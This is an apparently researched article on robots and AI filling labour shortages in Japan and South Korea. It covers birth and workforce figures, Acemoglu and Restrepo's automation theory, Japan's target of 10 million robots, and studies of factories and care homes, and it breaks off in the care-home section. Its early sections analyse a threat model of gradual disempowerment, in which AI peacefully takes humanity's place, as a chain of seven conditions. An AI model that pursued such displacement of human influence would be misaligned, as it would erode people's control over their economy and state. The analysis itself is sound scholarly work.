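# Robots and AI as replacements for missing workers, and whether this could lead to AI taking humanity's place

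## Shrinking workforces and the question they raise

For decades, Japan and South Korea have had too few births to sustain their populations in the long run, and employers in both countries struggle to staff building sites, care homes and town halls. Many of them now turn to robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person did or would have done. This kind looks harmless because the person whom the machine would replace never applied. Gioino (2026) gave the usual case for it in the Fortune magazine article *‘No one’s raising their hand’*: the robots are "not taking people's jobs, but filling the ones no one wants".

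People less often consider the combined effect after thirty or forty years. Each robot that fills a vacant job may do no harm, but together they may still produce a country, or a world, in which machines do most of what people used to do and people have lost the standing that came with doing it. Succession means AI systems taking over the place that humans hold in the world, whether by force or peacefully. A succession that began with retirements and unanswered job advertisements would be about as peaceful as possible. Judging whether it could happen first requires some demography.

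### Births

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Statisticians calculate it by adding the birth rates of women at each age from 15 to 49, so the result does not depend on how many old people live in a place. Tokyo, for example, ranks fourth among Japan's 47 prefectures in births per thousand residents but last in total fertility rate, at 0.98, according to 日本時事新聞's *2025年の合計特殊出生率、沖縄1.52が最高で東京0.98が最低 都道府県別* (2026), a news report on the health ministry's final figures.

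Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation is as large as the last without migration. It is about 2.1 rather than 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they could have children. Japan's rate in 2025 was 1.14. At that rate, a generation of children is a little over half the size of their parents' generation. Japan's health ministry counted 671,270 births that year, and both the rate and the number of births are the lowest on record.

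The newest data are slightly better. Births to Japanese nationals rose by 0.4% to 320,458 in the first half of 2026, the first rise for those months in 11 years, according to Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026). South Korea has a lower fertility rate but a much stronger rebound. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports 218,896 births from January to September, up 14.3% on the year before, and a third-quarter fertility rate of 0.9, still less than half of replacement level. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that deaths outnumbered births by 4,705 that month, and that marriages, which tend to rise or fall before births do, fell by 11.7%.

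### People of working age

Japan's total population peaked at 128.08 million in 2008. Official projections put it at 104.68 million in 2050 and 87 million in 2070, according to *持続可能な地方行財政のあり方に関する研究会 報告書* (2025), a report by a study panel at the internal affairs ministry (総務省). The table adds figures for the working-age population (ages 15 to 64) from *高齢化の現状と将来像* (2026), part of the yearly report on ageing by the Cabinet Office (内閣府).

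| Japan | Total (millions) | Aged 15–64 (millions) | People aged 15–64 for each person of 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 84.1 | 50.2 | 12.1 |
| 1995 | 125.6 | 87.2 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 123.2 | 73.5 | 2.0 |
| 2040 (projected) | 112.8 | 62.1 | 1.6 |
| 2050 (projected) | 104.7 | 55.4 | 1.4 |
| 2070 (projected) | 87.0 | 45.4 | 1.3 |

The 2025 row is an estimate carried forward from the 2020 census. The 2025 census counted 122,972,528 people on 1 October, about a quarter of a million fewer than the estimate and 2.5% fewer than in 2020, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026). The population had fallen by only 0.7% between 2015 and 2020.

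The steepest decline in Japan's workforce is still to come. The working-age population fell by 200,000, or 0.27%, in the year to July 2025, according to *人口推計*, the population estimates of the Statistics Bureau (総務省統計局). Between 2035 and 2040 it is projected to fall by about a million a year. Japan's second baby boomers, born in the early 1970s when there were two million or more births a year, will be reaching retirement then, and there will be about a third as many people in their early twenties to replace them.

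The projection already appears to have overestimated births and underestimated immigration. It put births to Japanese nationals in 2025 at 749,000, nearly 80,000 more than there were, and did not show births falling to the actual level until after 2040. It also had the foreign population growing from 3.76 million at the end of 2024 to 7.29 million in 2050, an increase of under 140,000 a year. In 2025 alone, the number of foreign residents on Japan's resident register rose by 354,000, according to Xinhua's *Population of Japanese nationals falls below 120 mln for 1st time* (2026). The projected population of 87 million in 2070 therefore already assumes immigration, since it includes 9.39 million foreign residents. More births could not add workers by 2040, because everyone who will be 15 or older by the end of that year is already alive. Only migration or longer working lives can add workers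 before then.

South Korea's workforce is shrinking while its total population is still holding steady. In the 2025 census, the total rose by only about 10,000 in a year, while the working-age population fell by nearly 400,000 (이, 2026, *잠재성장률 좌우하는 생산연령인구 비중 70% 밑으로…짙어지는 초고령사회 그늘*). The share of people aged 15 to 64 dropped below 70% for the first time (Financial News, 2026, *South Korea Enters the Era of an 'Aging Nation'*). In December 2023, the national statistics office projected that the total population would fall from 51.7 million in 2022 to 36.2 million in 2072, and the working-age population from 36.7 million to 16.6 million. The office made that projection before the current rise in births began.

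### What a shortage is

A labour shortage means that employers have more jobs than people willing to fill them at the going pay and conditions, so those terms matter as much as the number of people. Japan has 9.43 million people aged 65 or over in work, 26% of that age group, and the number has risen for 22 years in a row, according to FNNプライムオンライン's *65歳以上の人口29.6％で過去最高 日本が世界トップ* (2026). None of them is counted in the working-age population. The supply of workers depends on who is willing to work, until what age and on what terms, all of which employers and governments can influence.

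Local government shows how the two causes mix. 総務省's *人口減少時代における持続可能な地方行政のあり方について* (2026), a set of slides from the internal affairs ministry, cites a 2022 survey of 95 municipalities about hiring engineers and other technical staff. Forty-five got almost no applicants. Nine had applicants who withdrew, or recruits who left within a few years, and seven could not offer a career path. The last two problems are about the job, and a larger population would not fix them. The same slides describe a village of about 1,500 people where a single general clerk runs the water supply and also handles housing, refuse, traffic safety and dog vaccinations. It is hard to say whether the village has no engineer because there are too few engineers or because engineers would not want the job.

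Higher pay is therefore always part of the answer to a shortage, but it does less for a country than for a single employer. A care home that raises its wages can fill its posts by drawing staff from another care home, which is then short of staff itself. For the country as a whole, better pay helps only so far as it brings in people who were not working, persuades others to work longer, attracts migrants, or makes some services so expensive that customers give them up. Ally Warson, a venture investor whose firm has money in a maker of construction robots, argued for robots in an interview with Gioino by saying that "no one wants to do these jobs". That statement leaves out what the jobs pay.

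The most often cited estimate of Japan's labour shortage is 11 million missing workers by 2040. It was published in March 2023 by Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of the staffing and job-advertising company Recruit. In the institute's simulation, the supply of labour falls from about 66 million people in 2022 to under 58 million in 2040 while demand stays roughly flat, leaving a gap of 11 million. The estimate assumes that a smaller and older population will want about as much work done as today's does. It also leaves out anything people do to close the gap in the meantime, such as the increased automation that the institute lists among its remedies. Japan will never have 11 million empty posts, because long before that wages will rise, firms will close, machines will arrive or work will go undone. The estimate is better read as how much Japan has to adjust if demand holds up.

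The Recruit Works figure is easy to confuse with two others. Japan's working-age population fell by 10.81 million between 1990 and 2020, according to the 総務省 panel, and is projected to fall by another 11.4 million between 2025 and 2040, as the table shows. The similarity is a coincidence, because those two figures count working-age people, while the Recruit Works figure compares the work to be done with the workers available.

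### From empty posts to succession

For unfilled jobs to end with AI in humanity's place, all of the following would have to be true.

1. A shortage brings machines. Employers who cannot hire would have to buy robots and software, when they could also pay more, shrink or close. Japan's government is counting on it, with a target of 10 million robots. Gioino cites a 2024 survey by Reuters and Nikkei in which labour shortages were the main force pushing Japanese firms towards automation and AI. That is evidence about the reasons firms give, and a shortage is a more comfortable reason to give than the wage bill.
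2. Machines fill empty posts without dismissals. A vacated role is a post or social function left empty because its holder retired, moved or died and no person followed. Incremental substitution is the gradual filling of such posts by machines, with no one dismissed to make room. Its opposite is displacement: removing a person from a role, or barring one who seeks it. An employer who stops hiring beginners because software does their work has dismissed nobody and has still displaced someone.
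3. Other answers are not chosen. Immigration is the main one, along with later retirement, better pay and doing without some services.
4. Institutions are rebuilt around machines. Firms, hospitals and town halls would have to change their buildings, rules and training so that the work no longer makes sense with people alone.
5. Going back becomes hard. Economists call this lock-in: a state in which going back costs so much that people keep an earlier choice even when a better one exists.
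6. Human influence falls with human work. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. People might instead keep their influence through votes, ownership and law whether or not they work.
7. The population does not recover. If births rise far enough, or enough migrants settle, there will again be people who want the roles.

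If each of the seven conditions had an 80% chance of being met and they were independent, all seven would be met about 21% of the time. But they are not independent, because meeting one can make another more likely. It is hard to go back once a town hall has been rebuilt around software, and a country that has automated its care homes has less reason to recruit foreign carers. The danger can also remain when a condition fails. If machines push people out as well as filling gaps, for example, the process is no longer gentle but the danger is still there.

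### Four meanings of humanity's place

The phrase "humanity's place" covers at least four things, and people can lose some of them while keeping the others.

The clearest way robots and AI could take humanity's place is by doing people's work. This loss of work is easy to measure, in hours or in the share of tasks that machines perform, and it may be welcome, since few people miss lifting heavy boxes.

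Holding a social role is different from doing tasks, because a role ties its holder to other people. A district nurse does a list of tasks, but is also someone the patients know and can thank or complain to, and who would notice if one of them stopped opening the door. A machine could do all of those tasks without anyone filling the role.

Deciding means having the say over what gets done, as a voter, owner, manager or official. People can decide without working. About three quarters of Japanese people over 65 have no job, and they still vote. But other people in Japan do the work, and no country has yet tried this with hardly anyone working. Depopulation can also leave decision-making positions unfilled, even where machines play no part. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) panel reports that small towns and villages already have trouble finding residents willing to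 stand for the local council.

The last possibility, that people die out and AI remains, is the most remote on current figures. Japan's projected population of 87 million in 2070 is about the same as in the early 1950s, but there would be only 1.3 people of working age for each person over 65, compared with about 12 then. The projections come nowhere near a Japan without people. However, the published table stops at 2070, and without migration the population would keep shrinking for as long as fertility stayed below replacement.

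## Why a shortage of workers leads to more machines

A shortage of workers does not by itself explain why employers buy machines, because they have other options when they cannot hire. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) offer the fullest explanation in *Demographics and Automation*, and they tested it on factory robots in 60 countries. Their theory of directed technological change holds that profit guides both which machines people invent and which ones they buy.

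Production work takes strength and dexterity, and the proportion of people doing it drops sharply from the early fifties. In their theory, Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore treat people aged 21 to 55, whom they call middle-aged, as production workers, and older people as supporting and service workers. When a population ages, factories have fewer production workers to choose from and bid up their wages, so machines that were too expensive before become worth buying. This demand makes inventing machines more profitable, so inventors extend the range of tasks that machines can do.

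### When a machine is worth buying

Acemoglu and Restrepo write the condition for automating a task as W / A > P, where W is the worker's wage, P is the cost of a machine over the same period, and A is the number of machines it takes to match one worker. This means the machine has to cost less per unit of output than the worker.

Suppose a machine costs 2.4 million yen a year and does 60% of one worker's job. At that rate, doing the whole job by machine costs 2.4 ÷ 0.6 = 4.0 million yen a year. An employer who pays 3.6 million yen a year for a worker will not buy the machine. If the wage cost rises to 4.2 million, the same employer will buy it, even though the machine has not improved.

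A machine that does only part of a job can reduce the number of workers an employer needs if the employer can split jobs up. Suppose each machine can do 60% of a job. An employer with five posts could use five machines to do the work of three people and have two people do the rest. An employer with only one post would still need somebody to do the other 40%.

At 4.2 million yen, the saving is less than 5%. In the model, each machine takes tasks away from production workers, which lowers their wages, but it also makes firms more productive, which raises demand for all workers. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, the first effect is larger.

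In this model, wages rise until no vacancies remain, so a shortage shows up only as higher pay. Real employers often leave pay unchanged and the post empty, and they can have good reason to. For example, a firm with ten workers on 3.6 million yen a year might have to offer 4.2 million to attract an eleventh. If it had to give the other ten the same raise, the new worker would cost it 10.2 million yen a year. A machine at 4.0 million a year would be much cheaper, even though the going wage is still 3.6 million. A shortage can therefore lead to automation without the general rise in wages that the theory describes.

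### What inventors do about it

In the model, one firm in each industry designs the machines. Its costs rise steeply as it automates more tasks, but each extra task earns it more when production workers are expensive. Ageing makes these workers more expensive, so it raises both the number of machines in use and the number of tasks that machines can do.

Suppose the higher wage in the example leads the machine's maker to improve it, so that it does 70% of the job at the same price. A full post now costs about 3.4 million yen, so the machine is worth buying even for employers who pay 3.6 million and have no trouble hiring. Acemoglu and Restrepo find a similar effect when they extend their model to a world of trading countries. Ageing countries develop the machines, and other countries adopt them later. Wages in the ageing countries do not end up lower than before, but wages and employment can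 fall in the countries that import the machines. Over 80% of the roughly 381,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. So a line of robots that fills empty posts in Japan may push people out of jobs elsewhere.

In the model, automation in one industry usually slows automation in others because it eases the competition for workers. But if machines save so much that the whole economy grows and wages rise anyway, further automation becomes profitable, and the same country could settle at either a low or a high level of it. The paper does not estimate which case the world is in.

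### The evidence from factory robots

Robot density is the number of robots relative to the number of workers. The 2014 figures below come from Acemoglu and Restrepo. The 2022 ranks are based on robots per manufacturing employee and come from *The Impact of Aging and AI on Japan's Labor Market* (Asao, Seitani and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper.

| Country | Robots per 1,000 industrial workers, 2014 | World rank in robot density, 2022 |
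|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 19.7 | 1 |
| Germany | 17.1 | 3 |
| Japan | 13.8 | 4 |
| United States | 8.4 | 10 |

Singapore had the second-highest robot density in 2022. Japan had the highest until 2009, when South Korea's use of robots surged and more Japanese production moved abroad, according to *Managing Japan's Shrinking Labor Force With AI and Robots* (Schneider, Hong and Le, 2018), an article in the IMF's magazine. Density also depends on what a country makes. In Japan, for example, the car and electrical machinery industries use most of the robots.

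The table fits the theory, but four countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main test compares robot adoption in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measure ageing by the change in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55 from 1990 to 2025, using forecasts for the later years. They look ahead because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one has to consider who will be available to hire a decade later. Ageing alone accounts for 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. If the ratio rises by 10 percentage points more in one country than in another, the first gains about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. The average gain over the period was about 3 robots per thousand workers.

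The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The working-paper version of *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) reports 0.9 extra robots, while the published article reports 1.6. If the United States aged like Germany, it would close 25% of its robot gap with Germany according to the working paper and 50% according to the published article. *Study*, the MIT News press article on the research, reports 80%, which comes from regressions that give more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors.

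The main regressions leave out Japan, although people often apply the theory to it. Until 2000, the industry federation that supplies the data counted other specialised machinery in Japan as robots, so the Japanese figures are not comparable over time. South Korea is in the sample and raises the estimate because it has the fastest ageing and the most robots. The relationship still holds when South Korea's influence is reduced, though some of the estimates are then smaller.

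#### Is ageing the cause?

Rich industrial countries might have both old populations and many robots without one causing the other. Or robots might affect ageing by changing how many young migrants a country attracts. To address both problems, Acemoglu and Restrepo use birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrument, meaning that they keep only the part of later ageing that those birth rates predict. People in 1955 were not considering factory robots when they decided whether to have children. The resulting estimate is slightly larger than the one without the instrument. In the smaller sample of mostly rich OECD countries, the old birth rates predict ageing less well, and Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that the instrument is close to weak there.

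Several other findings are hard to explain unless scarce production workers are behind them:

- Ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993. Current and expected ageing do.
- Ageing countries import more of other automatic equipment too, such as automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools. They do not import more manual tools, vending machines, laundry machines or computers, as they might if older people just wanted more automated things.
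- The effect is larger in industries that employ many people under 56. Ten points more ageing adds 0.25 robots per thousand workers a year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, and 0.05 in textiles.
- Ageing raises wages in manufacturing relative to the rest of the economy, though the estimates for middle-aged workers in particular are less precise.

The evidence on invention comes from trade and patents. Among 103 countries, this time including Japan, ageing accounts for about half the variation in robot exports as a share of machinery and other intermediate goods. Among 69 countries, 20 points more ageing, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, is associated with 24% more robot patents relative to other patents. The patent result is less certain. With the birth-rate instrument and controls for the size of manufacturing and the total number of patents, the estimate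 for all 69 countries is no longer distinguishable from zero, though it holds up among the OECD countries.

They found the same pattern inside the United States, across 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labour markets. There are no robot counts at that level, so they looked for integrators, the firms that install and program robots. Ten points more ageing raises a zone's chance of having an integrator by 6.45 percentage points, against an average chance of 20%. Without the birth-rate instrument, the effect is less than a quarter as large and barely distinguishable from zero. They attribute this to Americans moving to where the jobs are, which blurs the link between local ageing and robots. That is plausible, but the American result still depends almost entirely on the instrument.

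#### Age or numbers

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that changes in population size have no relationship with robot adoption once they account for the balance between older and younger workers. They note that this differs from the finding of two other economists, Abeliansky and Prettner, who linked automation to slower population growth. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, a country where every age group shrank by the same proportion would have no extra reason to buy robots.

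Japan's population is both shrinking and ageing, so both accounts can apply there, but they imply different timing. The second baby boomers will pass the threshold of 56 between about 2027 and 2030 and reach retirement in the late 2030s. On this evidence, the strongest push towards factory automation comes years before the steepest fall in the workforce.

Women are less likely than men to do factory work, so the theory predicts that where women make up more of the workforce, employers will be shorter of production workers and buy more robots. The study found no consistent sign of this and calls the result a puzzle. It also leaves open whether the mechanism is strong enough to produce as much automation as observed when the model uses realistic numbers.

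### Higher wages and a smaller share

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 19 industries in 24 countries from 1995 to 2007. They found that a ten-point increase in ageing lowered the labour share, the part of income paid to people for their work, by about three percentage points. Ageing had no clear effect on output per worker overall, but it helped industries suited to robots. Output per worker rose 16% more in an industry near the top of a scale of how much of the work robots can do than in one near the bottom. Acemoglu and Restrepo also expected the labour share to fall further in industries suited to robots. It did when they used a list of automatable industries from Boston Consulting Group, but when they used the task-based scale, the difference was too imprecise to tell.

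Workers can still be better off when machines replace people. The article by Schneider and colleagues describes IMF staff simulations in which machines can fully replace workers. For the G20 group of large economies, the simulations pointed to falling labour shares and rising inequality, with unemployment and lower wages along the way. For Japan alone, the same approach gave higher wages and faster growth. The section headed *For better or worse?* (2018) attributes this to the assumption that Japan's labour force shrinks and immigration does not make up the loss. The article gives only the direction of these results, not their size.

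Suppose a hundred workers do a hundred jobs, and machines take over twenty. If all hundred still want work, they compete for eighty jobs and pay falls. If twenty have retired, there is a job for each of the remaining eighty, and employers who want more work done have to compete for them.

The effect on workers then depends on whether machines take over work faster than the workforce shrinks. Japan's working-age population is projected to fall by only about 1.5% a year even in the late 2030s, when the decline is steepest. If machines took over work at 5% a year, Japan would have too many workers for the jobs left, like the other G20 countries. Schneider and colleagues point out that many Japanese women hold temporary and part-time jobs with tasks that are easy to automate. These women could lose their jobs even while the country is short of workers.

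Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units with 100 workers, who receive 60 of them. Later, 80 workers and more machines produce the same 100 units, and each worker's pay has risen by 10%. The workers now receive about 53 units. Each worker is richer, but the owners of the machines have gained more. For anyone worried about who will hold economic power in an automated country, labour's share probably matters more than wages.

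### Estimates that include generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could extend this mechanism to work that Acemoglu and Restrepo left out. In their model, machines do not do the support and service work of older workers, and in their data ageing has no effect on purchases of computers or on software patents. But Asao and colleagues report that Japanese industries with fewer workers under 35 hold more software per head, which suggests that ageing may have encouraged automation in offices too. They present this only as a correlation.

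The most explicit estimate is for South Korea, in *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Bank of Korea and IMF staff. It estimates that ageing alone would reduce output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050, assuming that the labour share stays at about 52% and that people of each age and sex keep working at today's rates. That loss corresponds to a fall of nearly 30% in the amount of labour. IMF staff, in Inter Press Service's *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn’t Have to Be Economic Destiny* (2025), similarly expect the labour force to shrink by more than a quarter by 2050.

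Chang and colleagues then add AI in three scenarios, and in each it replaces some workers. In one, AI also helps other workers do their jobs, and output rises by 8.4%. In another, it instead raises productivity across the board, and output rises by 4.2%. When it does both, output rises by 12.6%, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* reports that this narrows the fall in output to 2050 from 16.5% to 5.9%. AI fills most of the gap only if it works well alongside people. The least favourable scenario leaves more than three quarters of the loss in place.

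How much AI will add to productivity is very uncertain. The same paper lists ten-year forecasts for the United States that range from 9.2% down to between 0.53% and 0.66%. The lowest are from Acemoglu, who also developed the theory that a shortage of workers leads to more machines. All these forecasts date from 2023 and 2024. Chang and colleagues estimate which jobs AI can affect using scores from work published between 2021 and 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. Their calculation therefore probably understates the number of tasks AI can do, and both the output gain and the job losses could be larger than they calculate.

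Asao and colleagues are less hopeful about Japan. They sort occupations rather than forecast output, using two measures: exposure, meaning how far AI's abilities overlap with what the job requires, and whether AI is more likely to help the worker or replace them. Japan has a larger share of workers in jobs with low exposure than the other G7 countries, partly because so many people work in services. In South Korea, by the same method, about half of jobs are highly exposed. Asao and colleagues think AI could relieve shortages of clerks in Japan, and to some extent help in building and transport. They see little room for it in health and care, where older workers mostly do jobs that AI either cannot do or can only assist with. Their scores cover software but not physical AI, meaning AI that senses its surroundings and acts through a robot or vehicle, so a capable care robot would change their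 conclusion about care.

### Where a shortage does not bring machines

Japan is one of the most automated countries in the world, yet in 2024 about half of its firms told surveyors that they were short of qualified full-time staff, a record. Asao and colleagues found that industries with fewer young workers reported worse shortages five years later. This suggests that a shortage of workers doesn't reliably lead to more machines, or that more machines don't reliably end the shortage.

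Part of the reason is that employers cannot buy machines that do not exist, however high wages rise. Output per worker in Japanese manufacturing has roughly tripled since 1970, but in the rest of the economy it has risen by about 25%. Services make up three quarters of GDP. The worst shortages are in construction, information technology and medical services, and robots are still rare outside factories.

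Automation elsewhere could in principle free people to fill those posts, for example by letting office clerks move into care homes, but workers do not move that easily. Asao and colleagues score the difference in skills between occupations from 0, for identical requirements, to 1, for nothing in common. Professional work and cleaning score 0.99 on tasks. Fewer than a fifth of the job-changers who entered occupations with high AI exposure came from occupations with low exposure, and few people moved in the opposite direction.

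Inventors respond to what buyers will pay, and in care the government decides much of that, so a shortage of carers may not lead to better care machines as the theory predicts. In Japan, long-term care insurance sets the fees that providers receive. Suppose the machine costs 4.0 million yen for a full post, and a care home's fees allow it to pay 3.6 million. In a free market the home would raise its prices, offer workers 4.2 million, and then find the machine cheaper. With fixed fees it can afford neither, so the post stays empty and residents get slower or worse care. Schneider and colleagues cite Japanese research which found that labour shortages reduced the quality of services, with hospitals, schools, parcel delivery and government services among the worst affected.

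A government that holds down prices can still subsidise machines. If it covered a quarter of the machine's cost, automating a full post would cost the care home 3.0 million yen, and the home would buy at once. Officials would then decide how much of the work to automate, though the government could get more carers instead by spending the same money on fees.

Machines are harder to justify in small firms, which have fewer posts for them to fill. A machine that costs 9 million yen a year and does the work of three people costs 3 million per post in a large factory, but 9 million in a workshop with one vacancy. Small firms also find it harder to borrow, and software needs data and staff who know how to use it. In South Korea, Chang and colleagues found that only 4.3% of firms in a national business survey used AI in 2022, that large firms were more likely to use it, and that productivity gains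 appeared only in large, established firms. But small firms have the most trouble hiring, and Schneider and colleagues saw signs that those in Japan were investing in new technology for that reason. Cheap AI services that charge by use may help small firms more than robots have, since a firm can buy as little as it needs.

Some firms close instead of automating. Customers decline along with the workforce, and an employer with falling sales may not need to replace someone who leaves. The IMF's *As Korea Ages, Fiscal Reforms Can Help Safeguard Government Finances* (2026) estimates that each 1% fall in South Korea's population will reduce consumption by 1.6%, because older people tend to spend less. If a town lost 1% of its residents a year and its shops followed that ratio, sales would be about 18% lower after the 12 years that a robot lasts. A 68-year-old shopkeeper with no successor is unlikely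 to buy a robot in those conditions. When the shop closes, no machine replaces the shopkeeper, and any younger staff go to work for other employers, which eases the shortage a little.

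## What robots and AI have done in factories, care homes and offices

People usually claim that machines in ageing countries fill empty posts and push no one out. Sho Yamanaka of the investment firm Salesforce Ventures says in Digital Today that the motive for buying robots in Japan "has shifted from simple efficiency to industrial survival". If this is right, machines should appear where posts are empty, and the people who work there, or want to, should be no worse off. Research on Japanese factories and care homes mostly supports the claim for people already in work. The evidence on newcomers, mostly from South Korea, is less reassuring. Japan still has too few of the newest AI robots to draw conclusions about their effects.

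### Ten million robots on paper

Japan's government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in the country by 2040. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that Industry Minister Ryosei Akazawa announced this on 30 June 2026 and added restaurants, food manufacturing and medicine to the plan, bringing it to 18 fields. The target belongs to a strategy that the Cabinet Office (内閣府) and the other ministries concerned drew up in March 2026 and revised in May, though people often credit the target to the economy ministry. The strategy covers robots that move around and handle objects autonomously, but not self-driving cars or drones.

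Ten million would be about one robot for every six people of working age in the 2040 projection. It would also be twice the number of industrial robots in the whole world, which reached 5 million in 2025 according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release from the International Federation of Robotics. The 内閣府 roadmap attached to the strategy divides the target among fields, including these six:

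| Field | 2030 target | 2040 target |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing of many products in small batches | 160,000 | 2,210,000 |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Care | none set | 700,000 |
| Construction and civil engineering | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 |

In the five fields with targets for both years, the combined target rises from 347,000 robots to 6.15 million, an increase of about a third every year for ten years. According to a note in the roadmap, these figures assume that the ministries get all the policy resources they need. The strategy also admits that Japan's robot plans of 2015 and 2019 produced trials and showcase projects but led to less adoption than the government had hoped.

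Few Japanese companies use AI robots. Nikkei Research polled 492 of them for Reuters in May 2026, and 220 responded. About 4% of those, or roughly nine companies, were using AI robots, another 5% planned to, 25% were considering it and 66% had no plans, according to Allwork.Space's *One-Third Of Japanese Companies Eye AI Robots As Labor Shortages Intensify* (2026). Some 80% of transport equipment makers were using them or looking into it, while 94% of wholesalers had no plans. Only 11% of the interested companies were considering them for customer-facing work. Japan's worst shortages are mostly in services, so interest seems to be highest where robots are already familiar rather than where jobs are hardest to fill.

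Conventional factory robots, which repeat programmed movements, are far more common, but their numbers are growing slowly. Japanese factories installed 44,500 in 2024, 4% fewer than the year before, and had 450,500 in use, 3% more, according to The Robot Report. This implies that about 13,000 of the new robots added to the total and the rest replaced old ones. South Korean factories have installed about 31,000 a year since 2019, with no rise as the workforce began to shrink. South Korea still had the highest robot density in 2024, at 1,220 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, while Japan had slipped to fifth, with 446, according to IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

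The telecommunications company KDDI announced in October 2026 that it would spend 30 billion yen to supply more than 1,000 AI robots to shops, warehouses and factories by fiscal 2030 (News On Japan, *KDDI Plans 1,000 AI Robots to Tackle Labor Shortages by 2030*). The government's 2030 target for those three fields is 310,000, about 300 times as many. A hospital in Nagoya has tried out a wheeled humanoid robot that carries dishes on a tray, pictured in Udinmwen (2026), *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*.

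The 内閣府 roadmap gives the main reason for the slow start, which is that AI-controlled robots can so far do only simple tasks, and do them slowly and imprecisely. For the period to about 2030, the ministries therefore plan for robots that patrol or carry things, and they leave most work that needs fingers until later. As a result, the robots employers can buy often do different tasks from the ones they need workers for. For example, 62% of supermarket operators say they are short of part-time till staff, but the first AI robots for shops will clean floors and restock drinks, with till work coming later. Patrol robots that use public roads may need a person to operate them remotely, which would limit how much labour they save.

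A supermarket that uses a shelf-stocking robot could move the person who stocked the shelves to an empty till. It could also leave the till empty and cut that person's hours. Only the second choice takes work away from anyone. Researchers have had to study machines that have been in use for longer to find out which option employers choose.

### Factories

The best evidence on Japanese factories comes from *Robots and Employment* (2024), by the economists Daiji Adachi, Daisuke Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito, which covers 1978 to 2017. Simply comparing industries with many and few robots would be misleading, because a growing industry buys robots and hires people at the same time. The economists therefore used robot prices, which affected robot purchases for reasons unrelated to how the industry was doing.

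Japan's robot makers have long reported how many robots they ship, at what price, to which industry and for which job. Prices fell at different speeds for different kinds of robot. When welding robots became cheaper compared with assembly robots, car makers gained more than makers of electrical machinery, because cars need a lot of welding and electrical goods a lot of assembly. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito worked out how much cheaper robots had become for each industry, given the mix of jobs it used them for, and then compared what happened to employment.

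A 1% fall in the price of robots raised an industry's number of robots by about 1.5% and its employment by about 0.44%, so a 1% increase in robots went with about 0.28% more employment. In the same analysis for local labour markets, one additional robot per thousand workers raised employment by about 2.2%.

In an area with 100,000 workers, that last estimate means that 100 extra robots would add about 2,200 jobs, or 22 per robot. Since looking after a robot does not take 22 people, most of the gain would have to come from factories that cut their costs, sold more and hired people for the work robots did not do. Japanese car and electronics makers exported heavily over these years, so they had a large market in which to sell more. The study gives this as a likely reason its result is the opposite of the one for the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand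 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

The method depends on robot prices falling for technical reasons. If car makers bought so many welding robots that their own growth drove down the price, some of the apparent effect of robots would be due to that growth. Using prices reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

A more important limit is that the study compares industries and places with one another. Industries where robots became much cheaper had more workers than they would otherwise have had, but Japanese manufacturing as a whole shrank by a third, from about 15.7 million workers in 1992 to about 10.5 million in 2017. Some of the extra workers probably left other employers. The result is good evidence against the idea that robots caused the decline, but it does not show that robots filled vacancies. Japan's working-age population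 was still growing for about half the period, and few of these factories were as short of workers as care homes are now.

If the effect still holds, it's awkward for a government that wants robots to relieve a shortage, because firms that become more competitive with robots and hire more people increase the competition for workers. Robots that ease a shortage have to reduce the number of people an employer wants, and those are the robots that could also push people out of jobs. The scale effect also needs customers, which a car maker can find abroad but a care home in a shrinking town cannot.

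### Care homes

The claim that robots fill empty posts is strongest in care. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) roadmap projects that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers in 2040 and includes plans for 700,000 care robots by then. The first AI robots are meant to bring and clear away meals, tidy rooms and record residents' data. Lifting people, bathing them and helping them to the toilet are planned for after 2030. Care homes already use simpler devices, and two kinds of research on them seem to disagree.

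*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, was the first large statistical study. It used a survey that recorded the staff and robots in Japanese nursing homes. The robots included lifting aids and sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. Better-run homes might buy more robots and also keep staff more easily, so the study used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Generous subsidies made a home more likely to buy robots, however well it was run.

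Care homes that adopted robots employed more people, but the increase was in care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, such as part-time work, and not in regular staff. Homes with robots also had less difficulty keeping their staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which Eggleston and colleagues took as a sign that their work had become lighter, for example through less night duty. Nurses who depended on the night allowance might not have seen this as an improvement.

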